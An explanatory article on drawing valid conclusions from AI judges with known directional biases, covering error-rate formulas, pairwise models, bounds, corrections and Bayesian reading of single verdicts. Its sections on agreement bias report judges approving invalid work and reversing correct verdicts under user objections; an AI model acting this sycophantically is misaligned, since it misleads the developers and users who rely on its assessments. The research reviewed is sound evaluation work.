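# Drawing valid inferences from AI judges with known directional biases

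## What is an AI judge, and what does it mean for its bias to have a direction?

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges to test chatbots, rank competing models and mark written work, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that the judges' mistakes tended to be in the same direction.

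That tendency matters because the verdicts usually replace human labels that nobody collected. A developer who learns that a judge approved 81% of a chatbot's answers wants to know how many are good, and the right estimate depends on how the judge errs.

### Grading one answer, or choosing between two

In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score or a pass/fail verdict. For example, a maths teacher might give the judge a pupil's written solution and a reference answer and ask for a score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies this task, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studies a similar one, in which the judge awards exam points against defined criteria.

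In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one, or declares a tie. In a case given by Zheng and colleagues, someone asks two chatbots for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot repeats a phrase about the money supply three times, while the other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, prefers the fuller answer, and most readers would too.

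Comparing every pair of systems soon takes a great many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. A comparison also can't show that both answers are bad, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Single grades can miss small differences. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a case where attorneys' pairwise judgments put legal answers in almost exactly the right order, but the order from their rubric scores barely matched the right one.

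### Random error and directional bias

Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers, of which 50 are good, and each gets 80 right. Judge One rejects 10 good answers and approves 10 bad ones. Judge Two approves 20 bad answers and rejects no good ones. They are equally accurate, but only Judge Two has a directional bias, which is a tendency to err more often one way than the other. Anyone who knows this can trust Judge Two's rejections but has reason to be wary of its approvals.

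More data reduces the random error in an average score but not a directional bias. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as the sum of a system's average, several kinds of chance variation and a fixed offset for the judge, since some judges are lenient and others strict. In the paper's data, Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 80 questions averaged 8.58 out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash judged them and 6.90 when GPT-5.2 did, with 95% intervals extending no more than a quarter of a point either way. Extra questions would narrow those intervals without closing the gap between the judges, and a developer with only one of the two judges would see a precise score and no sign of a problem.

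A judge may change its verdict by chance when it receives the same prompt again. To separate this from bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice, and then send a version with a change that should not matter, such as the two answers in reverse order. If 5% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 20% change after the swap, they count the extra 15 points as bias.

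Three directional biases come up throughout the literature on AI judges.

Agreement bias is a tendency to approve what is presented or to side with the person asking. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the first tendency in models that checked feedback on students' faulty programs. The models recognised valid feedback well but also approved most of the invalid feedback. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied the second tendency and found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user raises it as a follow-up than when both answers appear side by side.

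Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 reverse its verdict when they swapped the order of two answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that the LLM judges of 2026 hardly do this.

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer or more elaborate answers more than their quality warrants. Its direction is less obvious than the name suggests, because a judge may reward padding as thorough or penalise it as long-winded.

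### From the true rate to the raw score

Four quantities describe pass-or-fail grading by an AI judge. The base rate, or true rate, is the share of answers that are good, usually in the opinion of careful human graders. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge approves. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The raw score, which most evaluations report, is the share of all answers that the judge approves, before any correction.

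Approvals come from two sources. Some are good answers that the judge recognised, and these make up the true rate times the sensitivity. The rest are bad answers that it let through: the share of bad answers, which is one minus the true rate, times the judge's rate of wrongly approving them, which is one minus the specificity. Adding the two gives

raw score = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

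If a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40% scores 1,000 answers, 600 of them good, it approves 570 of the good answers and 240 of the 400 bad ones. The raw score is then 81%, while the true rate is 60%. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same formula covers pairwise win rates, if "good" means that people prefer system A's answer and "approve" means that the judge prefers it.

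It helps to rearrange the formula:

raw score = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

This is a straight line. For the judge above, it runs from 60% for a system with no good answers to 95% for a perfect system, so differences in quality can change the score by at most 35 points.

The slope of that line, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is Youden's J, which medical statisticians have long used to assess diagnostic tests. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends choosing judges by it. J runs from −1 to 1. At zero, the judge approves good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. Below zero, it approves bad answers more often than good ones, so reversing its verdicts would improve them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves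 everything. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so J is zero, and its raw score is 100% regardless of how many answers are good.

A very lenient judge can still provide some information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a small model that, in one test, accepted about 79% of the wrong items and 88% of the right ones. Its J was therefore 0.09, which is poor but above zero.

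The raw score can be wrong even when a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both, and 90% of the answers are good. It will wrongly reject 18% of all answers and wrongly approve only 2%, so the formula gives a raw score of 74%. Whether a raw score is too high or too low therefore depends on the true rate as well as on the judge.

### A model of choosing between two answers

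Pairwise judging needs a model with room for position and length. The usual choice is an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of contests into ratings. In the version that Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, set out, the chance that the judge prefers answer A, shown first, to answer B is

P(judge prefers A) = σ( (q_A − q_B) + c × (x_A − x_B) + k )

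Here q is an answer's quality, and x is its length or some other measure of how elaborate it is. The strength of the length bias is c, and the strength of the position bias is k, which favours the answer shown first when it is positive and the answer shown second when it is negative. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any total z into a probability between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives an even chance.

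Suppose A is somewhat worse than B, with a quality gap of −0.5. An unbiased judge would prefer A 38% of the time. Now suppose A is also longer, which adds 0.6, and appears first, which adds another 0.3. The total becomes 0.4, and the judge prefers A, the worse answer, 60% of the time. If the evaluator swaps the order, the position term changes sign, the total falls to −0.2, and A wins 45% of the time. The length term stays the same because A is still the longer answer, so swapping can expose position bias but doesn't affect length bias.

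Katoch and colleagues use a model of the same form and add a term for a judge's preference for models from its own developer. Omitting a bias term can distort the other estimates. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that when the fitted model has no position term, the estimated response to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect grows, so a judge with a strong position bias looks almost insensitive to quality. The estimate stays at 1 when the model includes a position term.

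### One verdict, an overall rate, a comparison

A bias can distort three different things, and the damage to one says little about the damage to the others.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a single verdict should change our belief about an answer. It is the probability of the verdict if a claim about the answer is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The judge in the worked example approves 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so it is about 1.6 times as likely to approve a good answer as a bad one. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, however many other answers it has marked.

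For an overall rate, the worked example has already shown the effect, with 60% turning into 81%.

Comparisons between systems can come out better or worse than that. If the same judge grades a second system whose true rate is 80%, the raw score is 88%. The order is right, but a true lead of 20 points has shrunk to 7. Collot and colleagues show that if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the judge multiplies the true difference by J. This makes the lead harder to detect in a small test, but its direction is still correct as long as J is positive.

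Raw scores can rank systems in the wrong order when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a third system has a true rate of only 55%, but its bad answers are so persuasive that the judge's specificity on them drops to 25%. Its raw score is then 86%, higher than that of the first system, which is truly better. This can happen even if the judge doesn't know whose work it is marking. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out that a judge's errors can vary with the length of a task or the kind of failure, and different systems produce different mixtures of these.

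### Using a known bias as a bound or as a correction

Someone who knows that a judge is biased can use that knowledge to bound the true quantity or to correct the raw score. A bound is a value that the true quantity cannot exceed, or cannot fall below, under stated assumptions. Finding one requires knowing only the direction of the errors or a limit on them. A correction replaces the raw score with an estimate of the true rate, which requires knowing the size of the errors.

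Judge Two from the earlier example never rejects a good answer. It approved 70 of the 100 answers, so at most 70 are good. We can conclude this without knowing how many bad answers it approved.

Real judges do reject some good answers, so we assume a limit on their errors instead of a pure direction. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) work out what such limits imply in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. If the raw score is again 81% and the judge's sensitivity is at least 90%, the judge accepts at least nine-tenths of the good answers. Those accepted answers can't make up more than 81% of all answers, so the true rate is at most 90%. If the specificity is at least 30%, similar reasoning puts the true rate at 37% or more. This range is wide, but it contains the true rate of 60%.

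The limits must be both informative and correct. Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't help to know only that the judge approves good answers at least as often as bad ones. A judge that approves both equally often meets that condition, and its raw score is compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns that if the judge is worse than the assumed minimum, a test built on that minimum can produce more false alarms than it is supposed to allow.

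A correction solves the raw-score formula for the true rate:

true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

With the actual error rates, this gives 0.21 / 0.35, or 60%, which is the correct value. If the analyst believes that the specificity is 50% when it is 40%, the same formula gives 69%, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the result alone. Analysts normally estimate the error rates from a labelled sample, a set of items that have both a trusted human label and the judge's verdict.

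Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its exact value. The raw score alone does not identify the true rate, but the raw score and known error rates together do, provided J is not zero. If only limits on the error rates are known, they usually narrow the true rate to a range.

Ameur and colleagues advise correcting to a single number where labels show how the judge behaves on the kind of work in question, and reporting a range elsewhere. In one of their examples, a fifth of an AI agent's runs were of a kind for which the labels could not establish the judge's error rates. Successes among the remaining runs made up 44.5% of all runs. The uncovered fifth could have been all failures or all successes, so the true success rate lay between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from the short runs to the rest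 gave a single estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

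## How firmly are the directions of agreement, position and length bias known?

Agreement bias has the most consistent direction of the three. On most tasks studied, AI judges are more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. Length bias usually favours the more elaborate answer, though some judges have the opposite bias. Position bias has no general direction. Some judges favour the first answer, others favour the second, and at least one popular judge has done both in different studies.

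### Approving bad work

To measure a judge's readiness to approve, researchers need items that people have labelled good or bad, so they can calculate sensitivity and specificity separately. Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards approval, because a judge that approves everything will look accurate if most items are good.

Jain and colleagues had fourteen language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items in all, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback (their sensitivity), but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their specificity).

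Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). It approved nearly half of the invalid feedback and rejected only 16% of the valid feedback, so its error rates still show a bias towards approval. But it wrongly rejected more items than it wrongly approved, because valid feedback was so much more common. Out of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, a judge with these error rates would wrongly approve about 35 and wrongly reject about 150. Its raw score would be 81%, well below the true rate of 92.5%. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would wrongly approve 56 and wrongly reject 37, for a raw score of 94%.

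The largest error by any single judge in this study was an underestimate. The judge put the share of valid feedback from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%.

On other tasks, judges mostly err towards approval. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were stricter than the rest, catching more failures but also rejecting more successes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on maths and general reasoning, the three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) made 60–65% of their errors by approving a wrong answer.

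Agreement bias can be very strong, and it can also reverse. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on checking chatbot responses for human-rights violations, where approving too readily means missing a violation. Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. For Fanar, the ratio was about 20 to 1 with one prompt and 14 to 1 with another, and it fell to 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Another judge flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations throughout.

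*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, also reports a strict judge, which compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly approved 0.9%, giving a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than they could have been. The official answers may partly explain this strictness, since they show a judge what an answer leaves out.

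### Siding with the person asking

The second form of agreement bias needs a different test. The researcher either keeps the question fixed and changes who holds which opinion, or objects to the judge's verdict.

Kim and Khashabi also varied the follow-up objections. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to give way, even when it led to a wrong conclusion. Casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique did, even when the feedback gave no reasons.

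*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, including checks for unsafe and toxic content. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating the prompt, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted objections changed 25–71% of verdicts. These objections ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary material, because the researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure.

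Most of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, partly because of the design. The objection always opposed the judge's first verdict, so whenever that verdict was right, changing it was a mistake. The design also means that the bias was towards the challenger, not towards approval. A developer's objection to a failing grade will tend to raise the score, and a critic's objection to a passing grade will tend to lower it.

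The lean towards the user can even reverse when siding with the user means that someone else loses. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) told four models that the user and a friend had bet on a fact, and asked who had won. They used 100 questions, made the user right half the time, varied who came first in the prompt, and ran every version 50 times. The table averages their results over the two orders.

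| Judge | Ruled against the user when the user was right | Ruled for the user when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 18% |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. When the researchers dropped the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?", the bias against the user disappeared. They suspect that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when a third person stands to lose, but they did not test this. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. Still, the reversal shows that a bias measured in ordinary conversation may not carry over to a dispute between two people.

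### Favouring the first answer or the second

Measuring position bias is easier because it needs no human labels. The researcher shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and looks for verdicts that change.

The simplest summary of position bias is the share of verdicts that change when the answers are reversed, but it doesn't show which position a judge favours. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran this test on LLMBar, a test set that includes many bad answers with superficial appeal. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and four successive MiniMax models each changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts.

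Xu and colleagues did estimate a direction for fifteen judges. They built short answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality. They then added confident-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of quality. Each pool held 30 answers, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the length and position terms from the pairwise model described earlier, where positive values mean that the judge favours the elaborated answer and the answer shown first, respectively. The last column converts the position term into the chance that the judge prefers the first of two equally good, equally elaborated answers.

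| Judge | Pools | Length term | Position term | First answer's chance against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 75% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 81% |
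| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 85% |

The position term changes sign even among models from one developer. DeepSeek-chat strongly favours the second answer, DeepSeek-Coder strongly favours the first, and the two DeepSeek V4 models are close to neutral. The bias also persists in strong models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 have two of the largest positive terms.

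That seems to conflict with reports that position bias has nearly disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, with reasoning switched off. It measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, ignoring the direction. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the highest of the 21. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is free of position bias.

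Part of the conflict may arise because measured position bias depends on how close the answers are in quality. Suppose a judge has a position term of 1.36, as Claude Opus 4.8 does, and one answer is clearly better, by a quality gap of 4. The better answer wins 99.5% of the time when it comes first and 93% when it comes second. A test full of clear-cut pairs will therefore show little position bias, even though the same judge will often follow the order when two answers are close.

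Tests with two identical answers can also miss position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used such pairs and found that five models had a net preference of at most 0.04 for either position, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a judge that is allowed to declare a tie can easily do so when the answers are the same. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie on every pair of identical plain answers, yet order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't. The effect was small for GPT-5.5, whose rate of choosing the answer with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders.

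A judge with a signed position-bias score near zero can still change its verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) scored twelve judges from +1 (always chooses the first response) to −1 (always chooses the second), using 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The scores ranged from +0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.07 for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, but about a third of its verdicts changed when the order did. It chose the first position both times in 4.9% of cases and the second both times in 5.7%, so the two tendencies nearly cancelled out in the average.

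Some tests can detect bias in only one direction. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after a change that should not matter. The position test moves the better answer from first place to second. This overturned 7.9% of correct verdicts for DeepSeek-R1, 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25.4% for Kimi K2 and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B. A judge that favours the second answer would do well on this test, so a low figure rules out only a strong preference for the first.

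### Rewarding elaboration

Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. Researchers can write a short and a long version with the same content, or compare the judge's choices with those of people who saw the same answers.

Xu and colleagues took the first approach, and the five cheap judges at the top of their table have length terms between 0.98 and 1.78. If position has no effect, these judges prefer an elaborated answer to an equally good plain one 73–86% of the time. The terms for the frontier models run from +0.63 to −0.50, and most are small and positive. Each comes from only one to three pools, so the sign of a small term is uncertain. The length terms also depend on the assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated, which holds for these artificial answers but often fails for real ones.

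The judges seem to reward the appearance of substance more than the number of words. In a separate test with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but it penalised answers that Xu and colleagues had padded with obvious filler. Anyone who measured length bias with filler alone would conclude that this judge prefers short answers, which is the wrong direction for the well-written elaboration that chatbots produce.

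It isn't clear how widely the penalty for padding applies. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string to answers and still found an effect in small judges. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Soumik's judges also differed in their length bias. He expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The preference for length was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), and weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). The two highest scores are large enough to show a direction, but Claude's is a margin of six verdicts out of 50, which could easily be chance. When Soumik cut answers short, so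 that the longer version was more complete, all five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

JudgeBiasBench lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one. This overturned 11.2% of correct verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% from DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% from o4-mini and 66.0% from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model. As with position, the test can detect bias in only one direction, so a judge biased against long answers would pass it.

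Measuring length bias on real answers requires a human baseline. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%, so people shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. For judgments of overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the two responses were of similar length, and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. This is good evidence that judges lean towards longer responses, though Mikhailov and colleagues note that longer responses also differ in content, so length itself may not be the cause.

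Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no relation between length and verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used one prompt and one set of questions, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

Length bias reverses most clearly in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers use in training to give answers a numerical score. Four of them picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. For one Llama-based model, accuracy was 81% when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth model, DeBERTa, was more accurate when the correct solution was verbose (84%) than when it was concise (50%).

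### One judge, opposite directions

GPT-4o-mini's position bias changes direction between datasets, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to the direction. It favoured the second position on the short factual answers of Xu and colleagues and on the machine-written summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). In *BayesJudge*, order affected the outcome of 329 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 273 of them, and whichever came first in 27. But in the *PRIMEAPE* data it favoured the first position, choosing it in both orders in 22.1% of cases, against 6.7% for the second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it also chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

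The direction of Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias is just as uncertain. The model was almost neutral in the fifteen-judge table, but in *BayesJudge* it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once.

These studies used different prompts and kinds of answer, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversals. Other results suggest that both can matter. Adding examples to the prompt cut Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false alarms from as high as 20:1 to 5:1. In *Jagged Judges*, objections tended to push yes-or-no verdicts and 1-to-5 ratings of the same items in opposite directions. The *PRIMEAPE* judges had an average position score of +0.20 when judging relevance but only +0.06 when judging how natural a response sounded. The score was also more than twice as high in English as in Hindi.

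A claim about the direction of a bias therefore needs evidence from the same judge, with the same prompt, on the same kind of item. It also needs a date, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

The direction of a position bias is easy to check by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks the same position both times in 20 pairs, and in 15 of those it picks the second position. If it had no tendency to favour either position, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

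The direction of agreement bias takes more work to establish, because the evaluator needs enough bad items. If 7.5% of the items are bad, as in the study of programming feedback, a labelled sample of 200 contains only about 15 of them. If the judge rejects four of the 15, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from roughly 11% to 52%. Combined with a sensitivity of about 96%, this interval shows that the judge approves bad items at a higher rate than it rejects good ones. It doesn't show whether the raw score is too high, because at the top of the interval the judge would wrongly approve about as many items as it wrongly rejects.

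Evaluators will have to run such checks on the newest models themselves. The studies above include models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but none tests GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 as a judge.

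## What does a single verdict against the judge's bias prove?

A verdict against a judge's bias is often stronger evidence than a verdict in line with it. When a judge that approves nearly everything rejects an answer, the answer may have been bad enough to overcome the judge's bias. But verdicts against the bias can still be wrong more often than right, and from some judges they prove nothing.

### Damaging admissions and unwelcome advice

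Lawyers have long relied on a similar argument. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. One exception in the Federal Rules of Evidence covers statements against interest. A court may admit an unavailable witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) justify the exception on the grounds that people don't make statements that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

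The notes also describe a case where the argument fails. A suspect in custody who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying to win favour with the authorities, so the confession may serve the suspect's interest. The same words said to an acquaintance would count as a statement against interest. Circumstances matter for AI judges too. A judge that tends to side with the user goes against its bias when it rejects an answer the user has praised, but not when it rejects one the user has just criticised.

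A damaging admission doesn't make the rest of a confession more credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required courts to assess each remark separately when applying the hearsay exception for statements against interest. The Court warned, in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, that mixing falsehood with self-incriminating truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Similarly, if a lenient AI judge fails an answer but praises its use of sources, only the failing grade goes against the judge's bias.

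In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. An amendment in December 2024 requires courts to consider all the circumstances and any evidence that supports or undermines the statement. A statement admitted under the exception may still be false.

Political scientists have applied a related idea to advice. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modelled a rational decision-maker who has to rely on imperfect advisers. He showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, this person should choose sources that lean towards their own view (selective exposure), even if biased advice is neither cheaper nor valuable in itself. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. She argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation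 warns a leader of a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A leader is 80% confident that a policy is good, and will drop it only if that confidence falls below 50%. Two advisers have equally good evidence, but the favourable one needs more evidence against a policy before opposing it. The neutral adviser backs 77% of good policies and opposes 77% of bad ones. The favourable adviser backs 96% of good policies and opposes only 40% of bad ones.

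If the neutral adviser objects, the policy is still 54% likely to be good, so the leader goes ahead whatever this adviser recommends. If the favourable adviser objects, the probability is only 29%, so the leader drops the policy. Consulting the favourable adviser raises the share of right decisions from 80% to 85%, while consulting the neutral one leaves it at 80%.

Human advisers may also change what they say to suit the situation. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who may stop consulting a politically aligned adviser so that a better-informed but more biased one stays truthful. The calculations below assume that an AI judge doesn't adapt like this, so its error rates stay fixed.

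### What a rejection does to the odds

A typical judge in the programming-feedback study by Jain and colleagues had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 25%. It therefore rejected 25% of the bad items and 4% of the good ones. These rates give the likelihood ratio of each verdict:

rejection: 0.25 / 0.04 = 6.25 in favour of "bad"

approval: 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28 in favour of "good"

A rejection is thus much stronger evidence than an approval. How likely the item is to be bad also depends on how common bad items were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

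odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

In that study, about 7.5% of the items were bad, so the odds that an item was bad were 0.075 / 0.925, or 0.081. Multiplying by 6.25 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34% probability that a rejected item is bad. A rejected item is still about twice as likely to be good as bad.

Out of 1,000 items, 75 are bad and 925 are good. The judge rejects about 19 of the bad items and 37 of the good ones. It wrongly rejects only about 4% of the good items, but there are so many good items that the wrong rejections outnumber the correct ones.

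The rejections are still useful for deciding what to check by hand. A person who checked all 56 rejected items would find about 19 bad ones. Finding that many by checking items at random would take about 250 checks.

If half of 1,000 items are bad, the same judge rejects 125 of the 500 bad items and 20 of the 500 good ones. A rejected item therefore has an 86% chance of being bad.

Base rates can differ a lot even within one task. Human experts in the study found 4.6% of Claude Opus 3's feedback invalid, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4's. The table shows what the judge's verdicts would mean in each case, assuming its error rates stay the same.

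| Items | Bad before any verdict | Bad after a rejection | Bad after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from Claude Opus 3 | 4.6% | 23% | 4% |
| All labelled feedback | 7.5% | 34% | 6% |
| Feedback from GPT-4 | 13.5% | 49% | 11% |
| Half good, half bad (hypothetical) | 50% | 86% | 44% |

With this judge, a rejected item is more likely bad than good only if at least 14% of all the items judged are bad. An evaluator who doesn't know this base rate can say that a rejection multiplies the odds of a bad item by 6.25, but not whether the item is probably bad.

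### Why leniency alone is not enough

A rejection is strong evidence that an item is bad only when the judge rejects bad items much more often than good ones. A judge that rejected 4% of all items at random would be extremely lenient, but its rejections would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would be no evidence of an item's quality.

Disagreement from a source that usually agrees can even be evidence that the original answer was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked people which of two boxes contained more dots, then played them the recorded opinion of a virtual adviser. The participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time. The researchers designed one adviser to agree with 80% of those answers, but slightly more often when the answer was wrong (83%) than when it was right (79%). When this adviser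 disagreed, the chance that the participant's first answer was right rose from 70% to 75%.

A less lenient judge's rejections can be weaker evidence than a more lenient judge's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge of the programming feedback, rejects 53.5% of bad items and 16.2% of good ones, so its rejections have a likelihood ratio of only 3.3. If 7.5% of items are bad, an item it rejects has a 21% chance of being bad, compared with 34% for the more lenient judge. Gemini's approvals are stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.28, and it separates good items from bad better overall (Youden's J of 0.37 against 0.21).

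Technical failures can also make a rejection weaker evidence. In the same study, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs contained no usable label, for example because a field was missing or didn't match. If an evaluator counts these as rejections, and they are equally common for good and bad items, the likelihood ratio of a rejection by the lenient judge falls from 6.25 to 2.4, and the probability that a rejected item is bad falls from 34% to 16%.

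A rejection proves that an item is bad only if the judge never rejects good items (as with Judge Two in the first section). The proof then holds no matter how rare bad items are or how many of them the judge approves.

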